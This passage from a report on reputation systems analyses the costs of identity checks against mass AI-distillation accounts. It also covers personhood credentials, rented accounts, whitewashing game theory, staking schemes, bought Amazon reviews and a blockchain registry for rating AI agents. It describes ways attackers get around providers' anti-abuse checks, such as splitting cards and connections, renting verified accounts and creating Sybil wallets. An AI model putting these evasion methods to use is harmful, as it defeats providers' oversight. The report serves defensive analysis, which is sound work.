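Whether a check deters mass abuse depends on what an account costs and how much an attacker can use it before the provider closes it. If an identity costs *c* dollars and lasts for *n* exchanges, it adds *c*/*n* dollars to each exchange. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000). If each identity cost $20, it added about 3 cents per exchange. The table shows what 16 million exchanges would require at $20 per identity if accounts lasted for more or fewer exchanges.

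| Exchanges before closure | Identity cost per exchange | Accounts needed | Total identity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,700 | 0.3 cents | 2,400 | $48,000 |
| 670 | 3 cents | 24,000 | $480,000 |
| 67 | 30 cents | 240,000 | $4.8 million |
| 10 | $2 | 1.6 million | $32 million |

At the peak pace of the Alibaba campaign, an account sends 67 exchanges in just under two hours and 670 in about 19. A provider facing that pace would have to close accounts within two hours of first use to raise the cost to 30 cents.

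Making identities ten times more expensive would also raise the cost to 30 cents, but honest users would pay most of the increase. If a provider with a million honest users added $20 to the cost of opening an account, those users would pay $20 million in total, while the operators of 24,000 fraudulent accounts would pay $480,000. Faster detection costs honest users nothing unless the provider mistakes them for attackers.

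Linking accounts speeds up detection. Suppose every exchange has a 1 in 670 chance of exposing the account that sends it. If the provider closes only the exposed account, each account lasts 670 exchanges on average. Now suppose ten accounts share a payment card and the provider closes all ten when it catches one. The group still gets about 670 exchanges before the first exposure, but that is only 67 per account, and the identity cost rises to 30 cents per exchange. The attacker can respond by giving every account its own card and network connection, which makes each identity more expensive.

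A provider can also make each exchange less useful to distillers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced new methods that, on early evidence, cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the units of text the model uses to work through a problem. If distillers sent as many requests as before, the identity cost of the same amount of reasoning would rise from 3 cents to between 30 cents and $3, with no change to the sign-up process.

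These calculations apply to attackers who need volume. Someone who wants help with a single serious crime may need only a few exchanges, and $20 is a trivial cost to them. An identity check can deter that person only by making them afraid of being caught.

### Comparing the checks

The table compares six checks by what they demand of someone who wants many accounts and of everyone else.

| Check | Burden on someone who wants many accounts | Burden on honest users | Main weakness |
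|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Small, unless the provider limits accounts per card | Small, but impossible for people without a card | Stolen cards |
| Government ID with a live selfie | A document and a matching face for each account, if the provider refuses duplicates | A few minutes and a sensitive record | Fake images and recruited strangers |
| Business registration | Fees and paperwork for each company | Slow for new firms, impossible for people without one | Companies that exist only on paper |
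| Hardware-backed passkey | The price of a key, if each account needs its own | The price of a key and the risk of losing it | Does not show who holds the key |
| Personhood credential | Another person's credential for each extra account | Enrolment, possibly in person | Lending, and several issuers |
| Linking by behaviour | Separate cards, connections and habits for each account | None until the provider makes a mistake | Wrong links between people who share a network or employer |

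Payment cards are the weakest of these proofs of identity, but they help link accounts, as DeepSeek's shared payment methods showed. Attackers can also use stolen cards, which give them a false identity and charge the model's answers to someone else. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a digest of a news story about the later campaigns, mentions stolen credit cards.

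Anthropic asks for government ID in some cases, for example when a user wants certain capabilities or as part of a routine check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user must show a camera the original physical document, not a scan, screenshot or digital licence, and may also have to take a live selfie. The help page sets no limit on how many accounts one person may verify. To enforce such a limit, a provider has to compare each new applicant with everyone it has already verified. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the consultancy Forrester expects the checks to make it easier to connect users with their activity and to deter hackers.

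Selfies have become weaker evidence of identity because AI can generate lifelike faces and video. For this reason, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) urged standards bodies to reconsider their confidence in selfie checks that lack further evidence. Requiring a physical document makes forgery harder, but the provider still sees the document only through a camera that the applicant controls.

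Business registration suits programmes that admit only organisations. Companies are easy to set up in many places, so the age of the registration and evidence of real clients are more informative than the certificate. That is presumably why Anthropic asks small testing firms for a registration at least a year old. Registration also establishes which firm is responsible for an account used by hundreds of employees, which a check on one individual cannot do.

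### How personhood credentials work

Adler and colleagues propose a way for people to prove that they are human without handing over a passport. It involves a user, an issuer and a service, such as an AI provider. The issuer first confirms that the user is a real person who has no credential from that issuer yet. It could do this in person, or a state could offer one credential to each holder of a tax number. Some existing systems scan the iris, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a separate design study. The user can then keep the credential on their own device.

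When the user signs up for a service, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the user holds a valid credential. Beyond that, the service learns only a pseudonym, which stays the same whenever that person comes back. If the person tries to open a second account with the same credential, the service recognises the pseudonym and can refuse. Another service receives a different pseudonym, and the issuer and the services cannot connect the two even if they pool their records.

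The proposal works only if AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break the cryptography. The second condition seemed more likely to hold in 2024 than it does now that AI systems find flaws in cryptographic schemes. An issuer therefore needs a way to replace its algorithms without re-enrolling everyone.

If each provider knew a person by a different pseudonym, it could keep its own score for that person, but providers couldn't combine their records. That would rule out the shared list of excluded users that Feldman and colleagues propose for biology tools. To allow such a list, a designer has to give up some of the privacy, for example by letting providers that host the most dangerous tools agree to use one pseudonym between them. People would then have to trust that the group stays small.

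### Stolen, rented and resold accounts

Most of these checks happen when someone opens an account or asks for more access. Afterwards the account has resale value, which a good score increases. A buyer gets a clean history and can skip the slow first half of a build-and-exploit attack.

To prevent account theft, OpenAI has required individuals in its cyber programme to use a physical security key since 1 September 2026. The key holds a hardware-backed passkey, a secret that stays inside the device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the earlier ID check, which connects a real person to the account, from the key, which protects the account at later logins. The key also checks that the website is genuine, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, argues that this makes compromised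 accounts harder and more expensive to create and resell.

A key protects only the route that uses it, and programs often connect to a service by another route, with an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Wiz found the API keys of every agent on Moltbook in the open database, including one for an agent with more than 500,000 karma points. A thief could have used that key to post as the agent, with its full reputation. For high-risk access, a provider therefore needs to protect API keys as well, for instance by accepting them only from registered machines.

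No login check works against an owner who cooperates. Someone who rents out a verified account can hand over the physical key, repeat the selfie when asked, or send the customer's requests themselves. If the owner charges $100 for an account that lasts 670 exchanges, the rent adds about 15 cents to each exchange, which a well-funded developer could easily afford.

Providers can watch for signs that an account has a new user. An account that moves overnight from web design to malware analysis, or from one country to another, deserves a fresh check, although honest people also change jobs and travel. Providers can also give people more to lose by lending their accounts. If each person can hold only one personhood credential, anyone who rents theirs out risks their own access. Losing access is a serious threat to a security researcher, but not to somebody who never planned to use the service.

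Many unrelated people may share one reseller's account, so the account's score may be too low for innocent customers or too high for guilty ones. The provider can require the reseller to identify its customers and pass on a separate label for each. If the reseller refuses, the provider should treat the score as a record of how well the reseller controls its customers, not as evidence about any one of them.

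### Who lacks documents and who holds them

An ID check that takes most people five minutes can shut others out completely. Anthropic accepts government photo IDs from most countries, but it refuses temporary paper IDs and mobile driving licences. This excludes some refugees, people whose only document has expired, and people waiting for a replacement after a theft. People without a passport or driving licence may have no photo ID at all if their country doesn't issue identity cards. Anthropic lets people try again with another document and contact the company if that fails, which helps if a photograph was blurry but not if the person has no accepted ID.

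These users are no more likely than others to misuse a model, so a provider shouldn't treat a failed document check as bad conduct. It can give them ordinary access and a normal score, and require documents only for capabilities where a mistake could do serious harm. For everyday use, linking accounts by behaviour catches much of the mass fraud without requiring a passport.

Collecting identity documents also creates a target for data thieves. The company Persona collects and holds the IDs and selfies of Claude users. Anthropic decides how long to keep them and can view the records through Persona's system, for example when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, but it will hand data over when the law requires, and Persona may use it to improve its fraud prevention. OpenAI also uses Persona for its cyber programme, so a single breach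 could affect customers of both companies. A leak of selfies would be harder to recover from than the Moltbook leak, which exposed 35,000 email addresses, because people can replace an email address but not their face.

The larger danger is linking ID documents to the record of a user's conduct. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions without better options may build systems that link a person's legal identity to everything they do online. An AI provider's logs can contain medical questions, business plans and political opinions, and anonymity protects people who express such opinions under oppressive governments. A reputation system needs the log and proof that one person is behind it, but it rarely needs the name. The company that checks the ID could confirm that the applicant is a real person it hasn't verified before and give the provider only a random number. Investigators would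 then need a legal order to connect the number to a name, which would still deter some misuse of dangerous capabilities.

Personhood credentials go further, since nobody can make that connection, but the issuer can still refuse people. If every service required a credential from the same issuer, a person it refused would lose access to all of them. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers, so that people can choose between, say, a government and a network of people who know them. Somebody with credentials from three issuers could then open three accounts with the same provider. Three accounts are few for an attacker who needs 24,000, and most services can reasonably accept them to avoid letting one institution decide who may take part.

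## Treating newcomers and stopping bad actors from starting over

A provider that closes a fraudster's account will not always recognise the fraudster's next one. Until it does, the new account looks like any beginner's, so the banned user gets whatever the provider gives newcomers. This makes cold start (how to treat users with no record) and whitewashing (escaping a bad record by opening a new account) one problem. Stricter treatment of new accounts makes it harder for offenders to start over, but also harder for beginners to build a record.

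This problem appeared early in file-sharing networks, where users download files from one another and free riders download without sharing anything. *A New Approach to Cold Start in Peer to Peer File Sharing Networks* (2009) describes networks that serve every newcomer for a trial period and then label those who have shared nothing as free riders. Anyone labeled a free rider can rejoin under a new name and start another trial. A company could similarly rerelease a model with a bad record under another name.

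### Why free names rule out full cooperation

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much free names harm a community. In their game, players pair off at random each round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and as many new ones arrive, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up any name's history, but not who is behind the name.

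If nobody can change names, a simple rule keeps players honest. Each player cooperates with everyone except those who broke the rule in the last round, and cheats those players. Someone who breaks the rule by cheating gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round if they are still in the game. If each player has a 10% chance of leaving after each round (α = 0.1), the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the gain.

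The rule fails when name changes are free. A player can cheat, take a new name and meet a partner who cooperates with apparent newcomers. The player still gains 1 from cheating and loses nothing.

Full cooperation is possible even when players can change names, if everyone agrees to cheat forever once anyone has cheated. A cheater can't escape this punishment by taking a new name, because it affects everyone. But a single malicious player, or a lost connection that looks like cheating, would then end cooperation permanently. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds doesn't solve this, because in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

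### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick found a more robust arrangement in which newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. Established players cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. Anyone who breaks these rules has to take a new name and start over as a newcomer.

Let q be the probability that an established player collects dues from a newcomer. An established player who cheats out of turn gains 1 and, with probability 1 − α, is still there in the next round as a newcomer. With probability 1 − α the returning cheat then meets an established player, and paying dues costs 2. With probability α the cheat meets another newcomer and misses a chance to collect dues, which is worth 1. In a large population with few mistakes, cheating stops being profitable when

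q(1 − α)[2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1, or q ≥ 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

When players stay for 10 rounds on average (α = 0.1), established players have to collect dues in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. Each collection leaves the pair with a combined payoff of 1 instead of 2, and the average loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would earn. That is 0.5% for an average stay of 100 rounds, 5.3% for 10 rounds and 14% for four.

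In real communities, newcomers face dues in other forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and traders of cards for the game *Magic* who expected the person without a reputation to send their card first.

They also proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better when the population is large and mistakes happen. Established players must do well enough compared with newcomers that starting over is not worthwhile, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to established players. A slow start, in which newcomers deal only in small amounts, wastes more because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. This is an argument against low usage limits for new AI accounts. But the game assumes that every act of cheating does the same damage, so the result leaves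 out the main advantage of a usage limit, which is that it caps the damage a new account can do.

### What a new name has to cost

Dues are a hidden price for a new name. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Michal Feldman and John Chuang (2005) calculated how high an open price must be. Let R be what a player earns in a round of mutual cooperation, T what a player earns by cheating a cooperator, C the cost of a name and w the probability of another round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). An honest player buys one name and expects R/(1 − w) − C. A whitewasher buys a name for every round and expects (T − C)/(1 − w). Honesty pays better when

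C > (T − R)/w.

A new name must therefore cost more than the extra profit from cheating once, and the price must also make up for the chance that the cheater never needs another name. Feldman and Chuang set the payoff at 5 for cheating (T) and 3 for cooperating (R), so the extra profit is 2. With a 90% chance of another round, a name has to cost more than 2.22. With a 50% chance, it has to cost more than 4.

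The seller in the first section earned $10 from an honest sale and $15 from a dishonest one, so with w = 0.9 a new name has to cost more than $5.56. If a new account can also take $10,000 for laptops on which an honest seller would make $1,000, the extra profit is $9,000 and the name has to cost more than $10,000, which no honest beginner would pay. The right price depends on the most a new account can gain by cheating, so a site can often do more by limiting that gain than by raising the price.

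A designer can also leave the difficulty of getting a new name unchanged and adjust the starting score. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) recommends the highest starting reputation that still leaves users worse off if they start over. Milder punishment also makes starting over less attractive, whereas a ban for a small offence gives the offender a strong reason to return under a new name. *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring* (2013) presents a rating scheme that resists whitewashing because users with low ratings can expect nearly the same long-run payoff as users with high ones.

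Charging everyone the same entry fee can fail when some players are much richer than others, as Friedman and Resnick show with an example. With α = 0.1, a player who always meets cooperation earns 10 over an average stay. If rich players feel only a hundredth of any fee, it has to exceed about 111 to stop them from cheating and registering again. Poor players, who feel the whole fee, would never pay that much to enter a game worth 10 to them. Traupman (2007) likewise doubted that a fee could be high enough to prevent bad behaviour and low enough not to put off honest users.

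Friedman and Resnick preferred a system in which an intermediary certifies one permanent pseudonym for each person in a given community. The procedure uses encryption, but they compare it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a pseudonym inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the pseudonym, so the applicant can prove that the pseudonym is genuine, but the intermediary doesn't know which one it signed.

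Players may still use ordinary names, but others cheat anyone who does, so everyone chooses a permanent name and cooperation is almost complete again. The personhood credentials in the previous section serve the same purpose. Ford and Strauss proposed enforcing a limit of one pseudonym per person at in-person gatherings they called pseudonym parties.

A permanent name lets each person be a newcomer only once, so a community can treat newcomers well without giving bad actors repeated fresh starts. Using one name across more communities lets them share bans but reduces privacy, the same tradeoff that personhood credentials involve.

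### When penalising every newcomer helps

When users can replace their names, some penalty on newcomers is hard to avoid. Peer-to-peer research helps show when such a penalty does more good than harm. In their 2005 survey, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Feldman and Chuang cite a finding that 85% of users of the file-sharing network Gnutella were free riders.

*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Michal Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2006) models a network in which each user has a fixed level of generosity and shares files only if it exceeds the burden of sharing. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give the equations. If a fraction x of users share, the burden on each of them is 1/x, so it grows as fewer people share. If generosity is spread evenly between zero and a maximum of 5, a stable network has about 72% of its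 users sharing. If the maximum is below 4, the network collapses, because each person who stops sharing increases the burden on the rest.

Suppose the network can identify free riders and reduce their service by a fraction p. If a is what each user gains when everybody shares, then everybody shares once p exceeds 1/a. For a = 10, threatening to cut service by slightly more than 10% is enough, and nobody is penalized because nobody free rides.

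Whitewashing removes this advantage, because the network can no longer tell free riders from beginners and has to penalise all newcomers, including those who meant to share. In the 2004 version of the study (abstract in the SIGCOMM 2004 workshop papers), the researchers found that this penalty seriously harms the network only when many users come and go. In Friedman and Resnick's formula, the loss also grows as users' stays get shorter.

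A month of low limits matters little to a business that builds its product on a model and may keep the same account for years, but someone who needs a model for one weekend would spend the whole time on probation. Agents are the extreme case, because if a firm creates a new agent for every task, every agent is a newcomer and a penalty on newcomers applies to all of their work. The site can avoid this by judging a new agent on its owner's record.

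The penalty on newcomers can be lighter when cooperation is worth more. In another of Feldman and Chuang's models, helpful peers help those known to have helped others, and help strangers with some probability. Whitewashers never help anyone and always look like strangers. The helpful peers can win only if they help strangers less than half the time. Suppose that a helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, that 90% of peers are helpful, that they know each other's records 90% of the time, and that there is a 90% chance of another round. By Feldman and Chuang's formula, they can then help strangers at most 22% of the time. If the recipient gains 10, the limit rises to 39%.

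*Resource allocation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2015) proposes giving newcomers a low starting reputation when whitewashing is common and a higher one when it is rare. This makes sense if attacks come in waves. But whitewashing may be rare only because low starting reputations deter it, in which case raising them will bring it back. Honest people who join during a wave also start with a low reputation.

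### Build-and-exploit attacks

In a build-and-exploit attack, the attacker gives up an established account instead of a new one, and so has to replace a good record as well as a name. The attack is profitable if one abuse earns more than it costs to regain the same standing.

Suppose a marketplace limits new sellers to $200 of sales a month and raises the limit to $2,000 after six months. Sellers make 10% profit on honest sales, so a new seller earns $20 a month and an established seller earns $200. An established seller who takes a month's orders and ships nothing keeps $2,000, which is $1,800 more than honest trading would bring. Starting over with a new account costs the seller $1,080 in lost profit over the six months of probation. The seller still comes out $720 ahead and can repeat the fraud every seven months. Probation would have to last more than ten months to make the fraud unprofitable.

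Lowering the limit for established sellers doesn't help much here, because it reduces the value of a good record as well as the gain from cheating. Catching the cheat sooner works better. If the site freezes the account after a week, the seller gets away with about $500, or $450 more than a week's honest profit, and six months of probation is more than enough to deter cheating. So as a user's record improves, the site should raise the limit on the total they can take before anyone notices. For an AI account, that total is roughly the daily allowance multiplied by the number of days the provider needs to detect misuse. A provider that takes ten days to detect distillation should raise a daily allowance more cautiously than one that takes ten hours.

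Another remedy is to reduce standing in proportion to the harm. If a system counts dollars instead of sales, a seller who shipped $1,000 worth of phone cases and then stole $10,000 is left with a record of minus $9,000. But if new accounts are free, the seller can abandon that record and start again from zero. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) makes this point, arguing that rate limits and reputation losses larger than gains work only if identities have a cost.

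A system can also give less weight to older good conduct. An account with 24 clean months followed by a month of abuse still has a record that is 96% good in a plain average. If each month counts half as much as the month after it, the figure drops to 50%, which the provider will notice. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) uses a short history to deal with peers that turn on others after building a good record, which it calls "traitors".

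Fading also makes past misconduct count for less. In the same example, the account is back to 98% after five clean months, so an attacker could cheat twice a year and look respectable in between. A provider can prevent this by letting good conduct fade faster than bad. But then someone who returns from a year's parental leave will have lost most of their standing without doing anything wrong, so the provider should let returning users regain it faster than a beginner could earn it.

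None of these remedies deters someone who wants a single answer that could help build a weapon, so a long clean history should not be enough to get that answer.

### Entry routes for AI users

A provider can let newcomers earn trust on probation, leave a deposit, find someone to vouch for them or bring proof from elsewhere.

| Route | What starting again costs | What an honest newcomer pays | Who is shut out |
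|---|---|---|---|
| Probation with low limits | Another period under the limits | A delay | People who need full access at once or only briefly |
| Refundable deposit | The old deposit, if the provider detects the misuse | Money out of use, and the risk of a wrong verdict | People without spare money or an accepted way to pay |
| Vouching | Finding another member willing to take the risk | Time, and perhaps a favour owed | People who know no existing member |
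| Imported credential | Another person's or firm's document | Paperwork and some privacy | People without an accepted document, employer or certificate |

Probation suits ordinary use because it is the only one of these routes that requires nothing from newcomers in advance. However, an attacker can open hundreds of limited accounts unless the provider links them to one another.

A deposit charges offenders more than honest users. Suppose a provider wants misuse to cost an attacker $20 on average. With a fee, every user pays $20. If the provider catches half of all misuse, a $40 deposit costs attackers the same on average, while an honest user who gets it back after a year loses perhaps $2 in interest. But the provider must catch misuse and judge it correctly. If it wrongly keeps the deposits of 1% of honest users, the average cost is only 40 cents, but those few people each lose $40. Friedman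 and Resnick preferred fees to deposits on the internet because a deposit needs a central authority that users trust. An AI provider is already the authority over its own accounts, but it should not keep the forfeited money, because it would then profit each time it found a user guilty.

Vouching draws on knowledge that no form can capture, such as a colleague's sense of whether a researcher is careful. A colleague who stands to lose something will also think before vouching. Prost's design for a publishing network combines vouching with probation, and members stake their own reputation when they vouch. He has simulated part of the design but has not built it. Established members may vouch mostly for people like themselves, though, and some will sell their endorsements. A provider can limit the damage by allowing each member only a few endorsements a year.

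An imported credential helps prevent whitewashing if the provider stores it, but it does little to solve the cold-start problem. A record of the user's conduct with another provider would help with the cold start, but only if that provider agreed to release it and the user could not hide a bad record.

### A proposal to stake money on API access

*Economic Trust Staking as an Access Control Mechanism for AI Model Inference APIs* (Carroll, 2026) combines deposits, vouching and a score for customers who use a model through its API, the interface through which other software sends requests. Carroll published it on the day Anthropic announced the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and offers the scheme as a remedy. He has a commercial interest in it, because his firm, Percival Labs, had released software for such a network, called Vouch, a day earlier. The firm gives the general ideas to the public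 so that nobody can patent them, but it keeps the rights to its own scoring algorithms and would run the first registry of scores. It doesn't disclose the weights in the score, so outsiders cannot check how the system would rank them.

A customer with no stake and nobody to vouch for them gets low usage limits. Normal limits require a minimum stake and one person to vouch for the customer, and access to the model's step-by-step reasoning requires a larger stake and three people. The highest tier requires a substantial stake, five highly trusted people to vouch for the customer, and a verified web domain. If a jury of members confirms misuse, the customer and everyone who vouched for them can lose part of their stakes. Every participating provider can read the customer's score.

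Carroll estimates that 24,000 accounts would put at least $2.4 million at risk, or $100 each. Spread over the 16 million exchanges in the Anthropic case, that is 15 cents per exchange. His safeguards would reduce the attacker's losses. A first offence brings only a warning and a lower score, so an attacker whose accounts are each caught once loses no money. No single incident can take more than half of an account's stake, and even if every account lost that much, the loss would be 7.5 cents per exchange. Removing the safeguards would be a poor way to strengthen the scheme, because they protect honest customers from wrong verdicts.

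He expects the vouchers to be the real obstacle, because an attacker would need 24,000 separate trusted entities. But the published rules don't limit how many customers one member can vouch for. They prohibit circles, in which A vouches for B, B for C and C for A, but this doesn't fix the weakness Douceur found in vouching. If one accepted account vouches for ten others, each of those vouches for ten more, and so on, the fifth generation has 100,000 accounts. Limiting how fast scores can rise would slow this down, and capping endorsements would do more. Members also earn a return from the activity of the customers they vouch for, which rewards them for endorsing very heavy users such as distillers.

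People can abuse the free tier by opening many accounts, as they can with any free trial. Carroll guarantees everyone some access so that no provider can use the system to cut a person off completely. If that minimum were 20 exchanges a day, 24,000 accounts with no stake could make 480,000 exchanges a day and reach 16 million in just over a month. A provider would still need to link accounts or keep the most valuable outputs out of the free tier, as Carroll does with step-by-step reasoning.

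The scheme would shut out customers who can't afford the stake, don't know a member or can't use the Lightning Network, a Bitcoin payment system that Carroll's scheme uses for deposits. However, it would help some people whom the current cyber programmes exclude. The lone security researcher in the earlier example has no employer to answer for them, but may well have a former client or colleague who would stake money on their good conduct.

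## Collecting ratings that are hard to fake

After deciding who may join and on what terms, a provider or marketplace needs reports of what its members do. Providers write most of the reports on user accounts, but scores for agents, models and providers depend more on what customers choose to submit. These ratings can mislead even when every customer is honest, and fake ones can cost very little to produce.

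### Silence, retaliation and inflation

In the eBay data that Resnick and Zeckhauser studied, only about half of buyers rated the seller, and fewer than 1% of those ratings were negative. Real satisfaction was probably lower than the ratings suggest, because mildly disappointed buyers tended not to leave one. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2008) used the pattern of who left ratings and who didn't to estimate that about four in five eBay buyers were satisfied.

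In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, so that sales without a rating lowered the score. eBay's percentage divides positive ratings by all ratings. Take two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, one from 120 sales and the other from 300. Both score 99% on eBay's measure, but on the new measure the first scores 82.5% and the second 33%. The median seller scored 100% on eBay's measure and 67% on the new one. When eBay ranked sellers who did well on the new measure higher in some buyers' search results, those buyers were more likely to return to the site. The measure would be easier to game if sellers knew about it, because they could pester customers for ratings or use fake customers who always leave one.

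Some buyers kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Until May 2008, an eBay seller could wait for the buyer's rating and answer a negative with a negative. eBay then stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) measured the effect using separate, anonymous seller ratings that eBay had introduced a year earlier. Sellers couldn't trace these ratings to a buyer, so fear of retaliation should not have distorted them before or after the change. Buyers' satisfaction rose significantly, but sellers did not leave the site any faster. The researchers concluded that existing sellers had started to treat customers better, which means the change mainly reduced moral hazard. eBay made other changes for sellers that year, so the new rule may not be the only cause of the improvement. A drawback of the rule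 is that sellers can no longer use negative ratings to warn each other about buyers who don't pay.

Airbnb kept ratings in both directions but changed when people could see them. In a 2014 experiment, it hid reviews for some stays until both the host and the guest had written one or the review period had ended, and published reviews for other stays immediately. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, found that hiding reviews led people to write more of them, partly out of curiosity about what the other side had written. Retaliation fell, and so did the exchange of compliments, which made ratings slightly lower on average. However, the researchers found no sign that the more honest ratings helped guests avoid bad listings.

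Even when raters don't fear retaliation, they may be reluctant to hurt someone's livelihood. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studies an online market for freelance work. Employers' public ratings of freelancers rose over several years, but the private ratings they also gave, which freelancers never saw, did not rise in the same way. Some employers who privately reported a bad experience still gave a good public score. The paper attributes the rise to a feedback loop. When most freelancers have nearly five stars, a four does real damage, so a considerate employer gives a five, which raises the average and makes the next four more damaging. When the market later began showing employers each freelancer's combined private ratings, those started to rise too. Private ratings stay informative only while they have no consequences for the person rated, which limits their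 use in a reputation system, since its purpose is to create such consequences.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) studied Amazon sellers who paid for positive reviews. Research assistants joined private online groups, mostly on Facebook, where sellers recruited reviewers, and recorded which products the sellers promoted and for how long. The researchers then tracked those products' reviews, ratings, prices and sales rank on Amazon. They had seen the sellers recruiting, whereas studies of fake reviews usually have to guess which reviews are fake from their wording or timing.

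A later paper on the same market, *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), describes how sellers buy reviews. A seller posts a picture of the product, and an interested reviewer replies by private message. The reviewer buys the product on Amazon at full price and posts a five-star review. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal, along with the tax, the PayPal fee and sometimes a commission. Because the purchase is real, allowing only buyers to leave reviews does not prevent this. Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 groups a day used for these deals, and every review they saw sellers buy was positive.

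According to *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), more than 100 Facebook groups connected sellers with paid reviewers, and the largest had close to 200,000 members. Three quarters of the paid reviewers in the study said they got into the business through targeted Facebook ads. Facebook took most of the groups down after Amazon sued.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He et al.) reports that sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Buying reviews was associated with a short-term increase in average rating and number of reviews. The effect on sales is harder to measure, because a seller who buys reviews may also be cutting prices or advertising. To isolate it, the researchers used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy that affected ratings independently of sellers' plans. They found that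 manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

The evidence mostly suggests that sellers buy fake reviews to promote poor products, not to help good new ones overcome a cold start, which would do less harm. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for young products. This suggests that most of the products were poor and that real customers found out after paying. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but often too late to undo the sellers' short-term gain.

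### A public registry where anyone can rate an agent

Amazon can at least see purchases and delete reviews. ERC-8004, a standard for rating AI agents, has no company that can do this. It runs on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together and no single party can edit. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon after on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The three held 173,473 agents and about 155,000 feedback records by 13 May, when data collection ended for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

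One registry gives each agent an identity and another stores feedback. The standard also describes a third, for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed it on these blockchains during the study. People use a blockchain through wallets, each with a public address. Anyone can create as many wallets as they like, and each transaction costs a small fee called gas.

To rate an agent, a wallet sends the registry a transaction with the agent's number, a value and up to two tags that describe what the value measures, such as "quality" or "uptime". The rater can also link to a file with evidence, for example proof of payment. According to QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the registry takes the rater's address from the transaction itself, so nobody can file feedback in another wallet's name without stealing its key. Only the wallet that filed a record can revoke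 it, and the revoked record stays visible. The transaction proves which wallet left the rating, but not that the wallet's owner ever used the agent.

The standard's designers first planned to limit who could rate an agent. In the August 2025 draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), each agent authorised a customer to leave feedback when it accepted that customer's task. In the forum thread of the same name, *ERC-8004*, a participant who seems to be one of the designers explained that the agent could not withdraw this permission later because it would do so after every negative rating. A subsequent draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept the permission but described it as only a partial defence against spam, because an owner could still authorise Sybil identities. The registries now in use require no permission. This lets customers rate an agent without its consent, but it also lets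 a competitor who has never used the agent give it a bad rating.

The public record also brings back the conditions for retaliation that eBay and Airbnb removed. Each rating appears immediately with the rater's address. If the rater is also an agent, the agent it criticised can rate it badly in return or refuse its next order.

The values also don't share a scale. Most are ratings out of 100, but some raters use 0 to 5, some use 1 for yes and 0 for no, and some enter amounts of money. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenues. Sorting by tag doesn't fully fix this, because raters used the tag "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. An average of these values is meaningless, even if every rater is honest.

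### How cheaply someone can change a score

The registry's one rule against self-promotion is to reject feedback from any wallet it lists as the agent's owner or authorised operator. An owner can get around this by creating another wallet, sending it a few cents for gas and rating the agent from there. The registry compares addresses but cannot identify who controls them, which is the problem Douceur described. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found only one record from an agent's own owner among 980, but this tells us little about how often owners rate their agents from other wallets.

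The registry stores no official score. A reader chooses which records to include, and the registry can return their average. Xiong and colleagues asked how many perfect ratings someone would need to add to raise an agent's average to 90, which they used as the threshold for trust. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and nobody can give more than 100, the answer is

*k* = *n*(90 − *m*)/10, rounded up.

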